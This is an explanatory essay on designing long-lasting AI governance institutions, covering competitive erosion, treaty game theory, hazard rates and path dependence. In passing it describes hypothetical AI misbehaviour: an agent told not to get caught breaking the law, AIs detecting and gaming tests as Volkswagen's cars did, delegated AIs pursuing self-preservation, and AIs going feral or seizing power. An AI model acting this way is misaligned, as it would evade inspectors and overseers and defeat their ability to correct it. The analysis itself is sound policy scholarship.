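# Designing AI governance institutions to last over very long horizons

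## Why the durability of AI rules matters and how rules fail

AI governance means making and applying rules for artificial intelligence: statutes, treaties, technical standards, and AI companies' own policies. Most of this work concerns the next few years. A smaller literature covers the coming decades or centuries, and some writers argue that AI rules protect the long-run future only if they survive commercial competition, changes of government, and several generations of technology.

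An institution is a set of rules together with the people, bodies or machines that apply them. An inspection agency is one, and so is a company's release policy together with the committee behind it. Here, durability means a rule's continued effect on behaviour, so a law that nobody has enforced for fifty years has none, even though it still exists. Lawmakers who want durability often use entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, either by law (such as by requiring a two-thirds majority) or by giving strong groups a stake in it. A rule's amendment procedure is the set of steps for lawfully changing it. A strict procedure is one form of entrenchment, and it protects bad rules as well as good ones.

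### The selection argument

The case for durable AI rules starts with the competitive disadvantage of restraint. A developer may test a model for months before release, keep a person in charge of every large decision, or turn down military work. Rivals that do none of this have more money to spend, and some invest it in growth. Over time they gain a larger share of money, computing power and influence, and their practices spread. Competitive erosion is this weakening of a rule because those who ignore it gain on those who follow it.

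*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection applies to AI systems. Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection in any population, living or not: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since many different ones exist, developers build new versions from old ones, and users adopt some more than others. Hendrycks imagines one AI agent (a system that pursues goals with little supervision) told never to break the law, and a competitor told not to get caught. The competitor has all the law-abiding agent's options and a few more, so it does better wherever breaking the law is advantageous and goes unnoticed. He likewise expects companies and countries that refuse to hand decisions over to AI to grow more slowly than their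 rivals.

The mathematics behind this is the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in a population. In its simplest form

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is how fast its bearers multiply or grow, and a bar marks an average. Let z stand for restraint. If the more restrained actors grow more slowly, the covariance is negative and average restraint falls, although nobody has decided to lower it. The full equation has a second term for changes within each lineage, and that is where imitation, learning and regulation could push the other way.

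Over a long enough period, even a slightly lower growth rate can leave those who keep a rule with a small share of the total. Suppose two blocs start at equal size, and one keeps a rule that slows its growth to 2% a year while the other ignores the rule and grows by 3%. The bloc that keeps the rule has 27% of their combined size after a century and 5% after three centuries. If the other bloc grew by 12% a year instead, the first bloc's share would fall to 27% in a little over ten years.

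Suppose a treaty holds both blocs to the rule for fifty years and then lapses. They grow together until it lapses, and then the same decline begins. The pressure lasts as long as the competition does, so a rule that lapses while rivals are still competing may only postpone the decline.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which agents that spend time on humour, love, art or sport lose out to agents that only work and multiply. Restraint by a few agents would not help, because their share of the population would shrink. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits help agents survive and multiply. He thought this would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

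Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. It names three conditions that could each prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore its competitors. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of these conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones fail, the chance that none of them holds is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). If each chance is 50%, the result is 12.5%. Assadi does not defend any particular figure. The product is a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future only if such a future is inevitable when none of the conditions holds, which is a strong assumption.

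His list suggests that a rule on AI would have to last until one of the three conditions replaces it. On that view, a fifty-year treaty could be well worth having if something better arrived in year forty-nine. But a lapse before then may be hard to undo. Assadi points out that competition can change what the actors value, so people who regained control later would be making choices based on values that competition had already altered.

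### The objection from domestication

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Lewontin's conditions are so undemanding that dog breeding meets them. Breeders have made many dogs the opposite of selfish by selecting for meekness and obedience and killing or sterilising the aggressive ones. They argue that AI development is more like breeding than life in the wild, because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. They read Hendrycks as starting from natural selection in the minimal sense and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Competition also need not make a technology more dangerous. Aviation and nuclear power grew safer over decades of economic rivalry, and Hendrycks himself reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years. Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*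 (Quillette, May 2026).

This is a serious objection to a prediction about the character of AI systems, but it does less damage to the case for durable rules. The example of the two blocs above requires only firms or states that gain by dropping a restraint. The machines need not be selfish, and the people in charge may have plenty of foresight. Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, and larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and humanity never chose the outcome.

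Boudry and Friederich also qualify their examples, writing that competition need not erode safety provided that factors like consumer demand for safety, stringent regulation and liability law set the selection pressures. Regulation and liability law are rules that somebody has to keep in force. Consumer demand works well for airlines because passengers share the risk of a crash, but the buyer of an AI agent may bear very little of the harm it does to other people. They add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could breed its systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves and competing outside human control, could gravely endanger human societies. Their remedy is that humans must always stay in control of AI reproduction, which is also a rule and would be unusually demanding to keep for ever.

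They do have a longer-term reason for optimism. Human intelligence has been replacing blind selection for centuries, in farming, law and language, and they expect greater intelligence to continue the trend. Assadi accepts that choice and imitation now shape institutions more than selection does, but he thinks this is partly because technology has changed too fast for selection to eliminate the institutions that do badly at any one level of it. If technical change slows, selection may start to eliminate them. Both extrapolations are speculative. The disagreement about cost is more tractable. If customers will pay for a restraint, or it costs next to nothing, those who adopt it grow as fast as their rivals, and competition does not erode it. Whether an AI safety rule meets either condition is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from rule to rule.

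### Five ways a rule fails

A group of states could sign a treaty that forbids companies to train any AI model with more than a set amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) unless outside inspectors approve. The compute threshold is the treaty's regulatory trigger, the measurable condition that brings a system or company under a rule. The treaty could fail in at least five ways.

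The most obvious way for AI rules to fail is repeal or exit. The members of a treaty vote to end it, or one of them gives notice and leaves, perhaps because a new government considers the treaty its predecessor's mistake or because its companies are falling behind competitors. This kind of failure is public and usually lawful, and entrenchment is mainly a defence against it.

When a rule goes unenforced, its text stays in place but inspections no longer have much effect. This can happen because budgets shrink, inspectors fall behind the engineers, or developers learn how to pass inspections. Hendrycks cites the Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted freely on the road, and he thinks an AI system could similarly learn to detect a test. Unlike a repeal, non-enforcement rarely has a date that historians can find, and it can't be detected by counting the treaties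 in force.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. The inspectors in the example still visit and sign forms, but their standard has drifted to whatever the largest developers were already doing. Automating the inspectors might not help. Hendrycks observes that departments inside companies and governments develop interests of their own, starting with self-preservation, and he expects similar trouble when one AI delegates parts of a goal to others.

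A rule becomes obsolete when it is still in force and still followed but covers something that no longer matters much. If engineers reach the same capabilities with a tenth of the compute, dangerous models will fall below the compute threshold while inspectors keep checking the models above it. AI has already been through changes of this size. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ran on explicit rules that a person could read. A law passed that year requiring readable rules would have been of little use for the deep-learning systems of the 2010s, whose behaviour comes from training. Boudry and Friederich also note that nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas AI could do harm in many ways, some of which nobody has listed yet. Keeping rules from becoming obsolete requires a workable amendment procedure,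 but whatever makes a rule hard to repeal tends to make it hard to update as well.

Finally, stronger outsiders may defeat the institution. Even if the treaty's members keep every promise, a state that never signed could overtake them in wealth or arms and then ignore or replace their rules. The foragers lost this way. Hendrycks proposes an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs, assisted by humans, that would band together against any AI trying to seize power. He recognizes that it has the same limit, since it works only while no single agent is stronger than all the rest combined.

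*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) divides the threats to a long-lived institution into internal drift and external disruption. Most of the failures listed above are internal, but in practice the two kinds occur together. A government that fears a rival outside the treaty may tell its inspectors to go easy on domestic companies for years before it formally withdraws, and the records will show only the withdrawal.

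### The arithmetic of long horizons

The hazard rate, h, is the chance that an institution still alive at the start of a year ends during it. If h is the same every year, the chance of surviving T years is

S(T) = (1 − h)^T

An institution with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years.

| Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
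|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A good first decade is therefore weak evidence that an institution will last. Institutions with annual hazards of 1% and 0.01% will both probably survive ten years, but their chances of surviving a thousand are very different. The longest lifespans claimed in this literature require far lower hazards still. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it feasible for institutions to last for millions of years. A 50% chance of lasting one million years requires a constant hazard of about one in 1.4 million a year.

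The risks from separate ways of failing roughly add up. If each of the five has an independent 0.2% chance of happening each year, the total risk of failure is about 1% a year. Eliminating one completely, say by making repeal impossible, raises the chance of lasting a century from 37% to only 45%. If the ban on repeal also blocks amendment and so doubles the risk of obsolescence, the gain disappears.

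A constant hazard is a simplification. Hazards may fall with age, as people build their plans around a rule, or rise as the rule's assumptions become outdated. Bad years also cluster. A great war or a depression can end many institutions at once, so several treaties among the same states are not independent safeguards. When h is unknown, using its average can greatly understate survival. Suppose that half of all institutions have an annual hazard of 0.1% and half have 5%, but nobody can tell which are which. The average hazard is 2.55%, which the formula converts to less than an 8% chance of surviving a century. The true share of survivors is about 46%, nearly all of them from the low-hazard half. The results also depend on how an ending is defined. An institution that stopped affecting behaviour decades before its abolition will look more durable in the data than it was.

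### Where evidence could come from

Formal theory can show when parties will keep a rule without an outside enforcer, and when an established institution becomes hard to leave. Survival statistics on constitutions, treaties and international bodies give actual hazard rates, and histories of treaties and regulators help explain why particular ones ended. Laboratory experiments isolate single mechanisms, such as punishment or voting, over a few hours. AI rules have a record, but most of it dates from 2023 or later, and the proposals for institutions enforced by AI have none. All of this evidence has the same gap, because no known case combines a very long life with a technology that changes as fast as AI.

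## Game theory: rules that parties keep without an outside enforcer

States that sign an AI treaty have no court or police force above them to make them keep it. Constitutions pose a similar problem, because governments command the police who would have to enforce the constitution against them. Such rules have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps them out of self-interest, given what it expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, gives conditions under which such rules can exist.

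### Restraint in a repeated game

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, and each decides every year whether to keep the agreement. If both keep it, each receives a payoff of R. If both break it, each receives P, which is lower. A state that breaks it alone receives T (for temptation), the highest payoff, and the other state receives the lowest. In a single round, breaking the agreement gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other state does, so both break it and receive P, although both would have received R by keeping it.

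Repetition helps because a breach today can cost the breaker the other side's restraint tomorrow. Suppose each state keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and from then on breaks it every year. Let δ be the weight a state puts on the next year, so that at δ = 0.9 a payoff next year counts for 90% of the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Breaking it gives T once and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

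δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. If T rises to 20 and nothing else changes, the threshold is about 0.89.

The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that the agreement, or the person deciding, will still be there next year. A president who has a 30% chance of leaving office within the year and cares only about payoffs received in office has a δ of at most 0.7. Such a president would break the agreement at T = 20 even if the country would be better off keeping it.

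A fixed end date does more harm than an uncertain one, which only lowers δ. If both states know that the agreement ends in 2050, nothing deters a breach that year. They then have nothing to lose by breaking it in 2049, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the present. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, point out that far fewer kinds of behaviour are self-enforcing when the parties can foresee the date of collapse.

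All of this assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If the first state to break the agreement gains a lead that no one can later punish, it receives T every year, and no value of δ is high enough to deter it. Now suppose that a breach has only a probability q of producing such a lead. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R) / [(1 − q)(T − P)]

Restraint becomes impossible once q reaches 50% if T = 5, or about 11% if T = 20. Nobody knows what q would be for advanced AI, but if the prize is large, even a modest chance of a permanent lead rules out this kind of agreement.

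### Hidden breaches

Retaliation also requires somebody to notice the breach. If it stays hidden for k years, the breaker collects T in each of them before its payoff drops to P, and restraint needs

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

At δ = 0.9 and T = 5, k can be at most 6, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Any time the victim needs to organise a response also counts towards k. R is 3 and P is 1 throughout the table.

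| Temptation T | Threshold | Longest delay at δ = 0.9 | Longest delay at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 years | 68 years |
| 8 | 0.71 | 3 years | 33 years |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1 year | 11 years |
| 50 | 0.96 | restraint fails | 4 years |

This gives a fairly precise meaning to the requirement that enforcement of AI rules not decay. Inspectors who find every breach within four years protect the agreement while T, the payoff from cheating, is 5. If technical progress raises T to 8, the same inspectors on the same budget are too slow, and the agreement fails even though nobody has weakened it. Verification therefore has to get faster as the gains from cheating grow, unless something else limits those gains.

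Verification might help parties keep an agreement without an outside enforcer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns compliance mechanisms in AI chips, concedes that states could suddenly defect from an agreement that relies on verification. It argues that such an agreement would probably still be more stable than one without verification, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. This holds only as long as nobody compromises the mechanisms.

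### A pause with a shrinking window

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two AI powers, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumes work at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it waits two years, it has far more computing power and needs only 5.7 months. The capability gap is the same in both cases, but the leader has less than half the time to notice and respond.

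A fixed standard for inspectors fails under these conditions. Suppose the treaty requires them to detect any breach within a year, which is adequate at first. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 catches up with the leader after 8.6 months, so inspectors who detect the breach after ten months meet the standard but are too late.

In Gan's game a breach that goes unanswered is final, so the chance of getting caught in time, rather than patience, deters it. That chance has to be at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio as in the repeated game. Gan's payoffs, in the letters used here, are T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1, so the required chance is 32%. This requirement is low, but at that minimum a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

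Neither state will pay more for monitoring than the pause is worth to it. As the window for timely detection shrinks, maintaining a 32% chance of detection within it gets more expensive. In the main example, the cost exceeds the benefit after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, near the end of the planned 36-month pause, but if the price doubles, the pause never starts. The pause also never starts at the original price if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. If the treaty also commits both sides to the same verified safety research, the pause becomes safer and so more valuable, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

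Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and does not claim that they measure what governments want, but his results are sensitive to them. In the scenario behind his model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. When he substitutes that scenario's catastrophe risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breach by racing, so its threat to race is not credible. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. He also counts being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in his simulation an overtaken leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final milestone first.

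The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, because it holds in the model whenever the follower's computing power grows during the pause. A treaty that also froze each side's stock of chips would keep the window constant, but inspectors would then have to watch chip factories too.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

In an agreement between two states, it is obvious who has to respond to a breach. But when a ruler violates a constitution, many citizens have to respond together, and each of them is safer staying home. Weingast (1997) treats this as a coordination problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*.

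Suppose two groups of citizens can each resist the ruler or give in. A group loses 1 if it resists, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If the ruler violates the rights of both, each loses 3 unless they stop him. Each group then wants to resist if it expects the other to, and to give in otherwise. Both groups resisting and both giving in are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither group gains by changing its behaviour alone.

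A shrewd ruler will violate the rights of only one group. The other group gains nothing immediately from resisting, and it will help only if it expects to need help later. Suppose that standing aside today means losing 3 a year from next year on. Giving up 1 now to prevent this is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least 0.25, which is an easy condition to meet. It is harder to get both groups to regard the same acts as violations. Citizens differ in their interests and in what they think the state may do, and Weingast argues that they have trouble resolving such differences in a decentralised way.

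A constitution or a pact between rival elites can resolve disagreements about a ruler's limits by stating those limits in advance. The ruler then respects the limits out of self-interest, because he expects both groups to resist if he crosses them. Weingast applies the idea to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, after which political opponents shared a written list of things the Crown could not do. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, likewise argues that constitutional checks depend on focal points, which are outcomes that people expect mainly because they think everyone else expects them.

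For AI rules, this favours limits whose violation outsiders can recognise. The members of a treaty can establish whether a company trained a model above a set amount of compute without approval. But they could argue for years about whether it took "adequate precautions", which would give a government that wanted to avoid a confrontation an excuse not to act. Precise limits do become obsolete sooner. One way to reduce this problem is to make the amendment procedure as precise as the limit, with fixed dates and votes, so that bypassing it would also be an obvious breach.

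### Institutions that change their own conditions

In the models above, the payoffs either stay fixed or change for outside reasons. Greif and Laitin study how an institution can itself change them. They use the term quasi-parameter for a condition that people treat as fixed when they decide whether to follow the rules today, but that the institution alters over the years. Wealth, military strength and group loyalty are examples. An institution is self-reinforcing if these slow changes make people willing to keep its rules in a wider range of circumstances, and self-undermining if they narrow that range.

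Their main comparison is between medieval Genoa and Venice. From about 1096, elected consuls from the leading clans governed Genoa, and the clans kept the peace because each feared the others' soldiers. As peace made the city richer, control of it became more valuable, so the clans fortified their houses and recruited followers. The threat of conquest by the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa held them together until 1164, when civil wars in Germany distracted him and Genoa's clans began a long civil war. Before 1154 the clans had kept the peace without an outside threat, but by 1164 they had more to fight over.

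In 1194 the clans accepted a *podestà*, an outsider whom the city hired for one year to govern it with his own soldiers and judges. The city paid him at the end of a successful term. A clan that seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so his threat to oppose any clan that tried was credible. The arrangement was self-enforcing and worked for some time, but it depended on a military balance between the clans. Each clan still had good reason to arm, and the arrangement eventually collapsed.

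In Venice, the clans expected one another to unite against any clan that tried to take over. Offices and trading profits went to all the important clans, whatever their military strength. The nobles chose the doge, the head of state, through a long series of alternating lotteries and votes in which no family could have two members on the same committee. A private army brought little advantage under these rules, so the clans had less reason to build one, and over time the clans became less important in politics.

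An AI treaty would resemble Genoa's constitution if each side used the peace to stockpile chips and train engineers for when it ended. To resemble Venice's, it would have to give each side a continuing income or role that arming would not increase. The growth of computing power in Gan's model is an outside trend, but it would become a quasi-parameter if the pause itself led companies to build up reserves.

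Greif and Laitin also explain why an institution can weaken for decades and then collapse suddenly. People rarely observe the conditions that make a rule worth keeping, have little attention to give them, and do not know what others would do without the rule. So they keep following it until a crisis shows that it no longer serves their interests. Parties could therefore comply with an AI rule for a long time while their reasons for complying steadily disappear.

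Greif and Laitin identify the quasi-parameters already knowing the outcome, which weakens their historical evidence. They also leave open why Venice acquired better institutions, though they suggest that its clans started out more equal in wealth and arms and that it had a series of able leaders. Either could have helped Venice stay peaceful even under a worse constitution.

### Who joins

Results for two players do not carry over easily to many. According to the folk theorems of repeated games, any number of sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, objects that these theorems ignore renegotiation. If one of 200 states breaks a climate treaty, the other 199 can punish it by polluting more, but they would mostly hurt themselves. They would rather overlook the breach, and a state considering one can foresee this.

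States may also decline to join a treaty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) models participation when no third party can enforce the treaty. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that stable treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

A simple case of Barrett's 1998 model shows why. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and cutting pollution costs a country 2.5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Treaty members do whatever is best for them jointly, so they cut pollution only if there are at least three of them. With exactly three, none will leave, because the remaining two would stop cutting. With four, any member would gain by leaving, because the other three would keep cutting. The treaty therefore stays at three members and achieves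 3% of the gains from full cooperation.

If the cost is 94.5 instead, a treaty needs 95 members before cutting is worthwhile, and by the same reasoning all 95 stay. The treaty delivers 95% of the possible gains, but even full cooperation would be worth only 5.5 to each country, compared with 97.5 when cutting is cheap. The pessimistic conclusion is that large treaties are stable mainly when countries have the least to gain from cooperating.

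Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign because of a norm of compliance, so sanctions are unnecessary. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states sign treaties that require little of them. Barrett assumed that every member complies perfectly and found that, in the basic case, this does not increase the number of states in a stable treaty. Any threat strong enough to stop a state from quitting is also strong enough to make it comply. On this view, perfect verification would not bring a reluctant state into an AI treaty.

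Several things could make a larger treaty stable. In the model, outsiders enjoy the benefits for free, but members can make staying out costly, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with its trade restrictions. They can also reserve some benefits for themselves, such as access to advanced chips, or pay reluctant states to join. Cooperation is also easier to sustain if it becomes more rewarding as more countries take part.

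The number of countries that matter may also be small. If only two or three can train the most dangerous models, a treaty among them may be enough. However, that number will grow if training becomes cheaper. A state that stays out of an AI treaty could benefit from it without accepting its limits, and might even overtake the members.

### Many equilibria and uncertain payoffs

Even when restraint meets all of these conditions, mutual breach is usually also an equilibrium. Gan notes that in his own game, two states will both cheat if each expects the other to. Which equilibrium the parties reach depends on what they expect of each other, and those expectations cannot be derived from the mathematics. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying agreements that would fail than for predicting which ones will succeed.

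No one can measure the payoffs precisely enough to apply the formulas to a real treaty, either. In Gan's main example, each country gets half the control over the future if they race. Raising the leader's share to 55% brings the last date for cooperation forward from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and no government could estimate its prospects that precisely. The players in the model are also fixed, but real agreements have to survive elections, new companies, and shifts in power that may lead a declining state to prefer a confrontation now to a worse bargain later.

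The simple models also leave out false alarms, in which compliance is mistaken for a breach. If inspectors have a 2% chance of raising a false alarm each year and retaliation is permanent, the agreement has a 13% chance of lasting a century, even when neither side cheats. Temporary retaliation would let the agreement survive such mistakes, but it would also reduce the penalty for real cheating.

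## Increasing returns: theory of why established institutions persist

People build around a rule once it is in place. Companies buy equipment that fits it, officials learn to apply it, and lawyers write other rules that refer to it, so the rule gets harder to drop. Most of the models above omit this effect, so in them a rule is as easy to drop in its fiftieth year as in its first. Economists use the term "increasing returns" when each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive. Increasing returns are one source of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on early events that could have gone differently.

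### The urn

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw has a 50% chance of being red. If it is, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the next draw has a 67% chance of being red. A second red draw raises the chance to 75%.

After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls. Every possible mixture stays equally likely however long the process runs, so nobody can predict at the start whether red will end up with 2% of the urn or 98%. But red's share in any single urn soon settles, because each draw matters less as the urn fills. The first draw moves red's share by 17 percentage points, whereas a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls moves it by less than a tenth of a point. If an urn holds six red balls and four black,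 red's final share has a 95% chance of falling between about 30% and 86%. With 60 red and 40 black, that range narrows to between 50% and 69%.

An early run of one color from the urn changes the odds of every later draw, whereas an early run of heads hardly affects the final share of heads in a long series of coin tosses.

### Arthur's adoption model

In the urn model, both colours usually keep a share, but *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how one option can take over completely. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but both groups benefit more from a technology that many others already use. For example, a track gauge is more valuable to a railway if connecting lines use the same one.

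Suppose each adopter values their favourite of two technologies, A and B, 10 points above the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Everyone picks their favourite until one technology, say A, happens to lead by 11 adopters. After that, even those who prefer B choose A, so the lead keeps growing. Reaching that lead takes 121 adopters on average. If each earlier adopter adds 2 points, a lead of six is enough, and the average falls to 36. If earlier adopters add nothing, the market stays split roughly in half.

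The winning technology may not be the one that would have served people best in the long run, and it is hard to dislodge. When A's lead is 11, a subsidy of just over 1 point would win back the people who prefer B. After another 1,000 adopters, the subsidy would have to exceed 1,001 points. Arthur adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, because people try to choose the technology that others will choose.

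This favours introducing AI rules before companies have committed to other ways of working. However, the same process would protect a bad rule, or the absence of any rule, if companies had built their businesses around it.

### From technology to politics

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applies Arthur's four sources of increasing returns to political institutions. Large set-up costs give people a reason to stay with an option they have already invested in. Learning makes them better at using it. Coordination effects make an option worth more to each user when others use it too. Adaptive expectations lead people to back the option they expect to win, which helps it win. The economic historian Douglass North had argued that all four apply to institutions, and that institutions also reinforce one another.

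Pierson argues that politics corrects its mistakes less reliably than markets do. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job, but a citizen who dislikes a law still has to obey it. Competitors rarely drive a badly designed agency out of business. Policies have no equivalent of a price to show how well they are working, and their effects may take years to appear. Politicians have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on a shortfall in the state pension system that he said would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A politician who changes course bears the burden early, and the benefit often goes to a successor. Lawmakers also often entrench rules so that their opponents cannot undo them.

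As evidence of persistence, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least 50 years, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. But Skocpol selected groups that had already become very large, so the figures are little evidence of how likely a new group is to last. They also don't distinguish increasing returns from other reasons a group might last, such as a cause that stayed popular.

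Pierson allows that a government can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain's did when it adopted the metric system. He thinks this was feasible because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting people to do it together. If companies follow an AI standard only because others follow it, a government could replace it in the same way.

### Rules that create their own defenders

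*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes formal entrenchment, by law, from functional entrenchment, such as by giving strong groups a stake in a rule. Its main example of functional entrenchment is Social Security, the American state pension programme. Congress can repeal the programme by an ordinary vote, but Franklin Roosevelt intended repeal to be politically impossible. Before Social Security existed, older Americans were neither very active in politics nor very powerful. The programme gave them benefits to protect and resources for organising.

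Levinson and Sachs argue that formal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of stability, since courts and politicians can change what a constitution means without amending its text. They describe how a coalition that expects to lose power could protect its climate policy by creating tradeable emissions permits, whose owners would lose money if the policy ended. The coalition could also weaken the policy's opponents or move decisions to a sympathetic agency.

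A licence to train large AI models might work like those permits. Companies that already had one would want to keep the licensing system because it would hinder new competitors. They would also want lenient inspections. The companies best able to defend the system could therefore be the most likely to capture the regulator.

Governments can also dismantle a constituency. In 2011 Wisconsin restricted collective bargaining by public employees and stopped their unions from collecting dues through the payroll. Levinson and Sachs report that union representation among these employees fell from 53.4% to 37.6% within two years.

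In an interview with DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game*, the sociologist Paul Starr notes that in 1860 Americans had more money invested in slaves than in railways and manufacturing. The owners' stake helped keep slavery in place, and it took a war to end it.

### Four possible AI arrangements

The following applications to AI are inferences from the theory, since nobody has yet measured these effects over a long period.

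| Arrangement | Why members would find it costly to abandon | When it would bind a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared audit standard | One audit satisfies many customers and regulators, and auditors have learned the method | It wants to sell to those customers or in those countries |
| Chip-tracking hardware | Manufacturers have paid to design it into their chips, and inspectors rely on its data | It has to buy chips from those manufacturers |
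| Insurance terms | Insurers have spent years collecting claims data to price the risk | A law, customer or lender requires it to be insured |
| Trained inspection profession | Training takes years, and inspectors' careers depend on the rule | A government with authority over it sends the inspectors |

Increasing returns discourage members from leaving an institution, but they have no such effect on a developer that never joined. That developer will comply only if it needs something that the members control. Chip tracking probably has the widest reach, because nobody can train a large model without chips. But a state with its own chip factories could avoid tracking, and tracking might give states a reason to build them. Chips also become outdated, so manufacturers would have to include tracking hardware in every new generation.

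Insurance terms would do little to restrain a military programme or a developer rich enough to cover its own losses. An audit standard would not reach a company that used its models only internally, unless the law required an audit. A profession of inspectors could lobby strongly for the rule at home, but it would have no power over a foreign developer that sold nothing there.

Coordination can also unravel. Suppose 40 companies share an audit standard, and each gains 1 point for every company that uses it. The burden of following it is 38 points for ten of the companies, 35 for another ten, and 25 for the remaining twenty. They all keep the standard because it is worth 40 points to each of them. If the burden on the first ten rises to 45, they leave, and the standard is then worth only 30 to the others. The next ten leave as well, which reduces its value to 20, so the last twenty also give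 it up, even though their own burden never changed.

### The keyboard dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known supposed example of lock-in to an inferior technology, but *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. A US Navy test of August Dvorak's rival layout reportedly increased production by about 74% after some training (Library of Congress, 2023), but this is weak evidence because Dvorak was the Navy's efficiency expert at the time. In January 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, announced its own experiment, but within months it decided to stay with QWERTY.

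Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) separates the claim that some things are durable from the stronger claim that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them. In later work that Pierson discusses, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that people rarely get stuck in avoidable ways, because investors can profit by backing whatever is better in the long run. Pierson replies that this argument does not apply to institutions, since nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital to build one.

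His reply is persuasive about institutions that benefit everyone a little. A costly AI rule is a harder case because a developer that drops it may keep most of the gain for itself. For that developer, keeping the rule is like keeping the inferior keyboard. The rule will last only if the stronger claim is true, and companies sometimes don't switch even when the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Otherwise, increasing returns will delay competitive erosion only until the gain from breaking the rule exceeds that cost. With AI, that gain could grow quickly.

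### Rules that change without repeal

Other critics accept that institutions persist but doubt that they stay the same. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* argues that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as sudden ones. One of its examples is the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, which began to take shape in the thirteenth century and survived the arrival of democracy.

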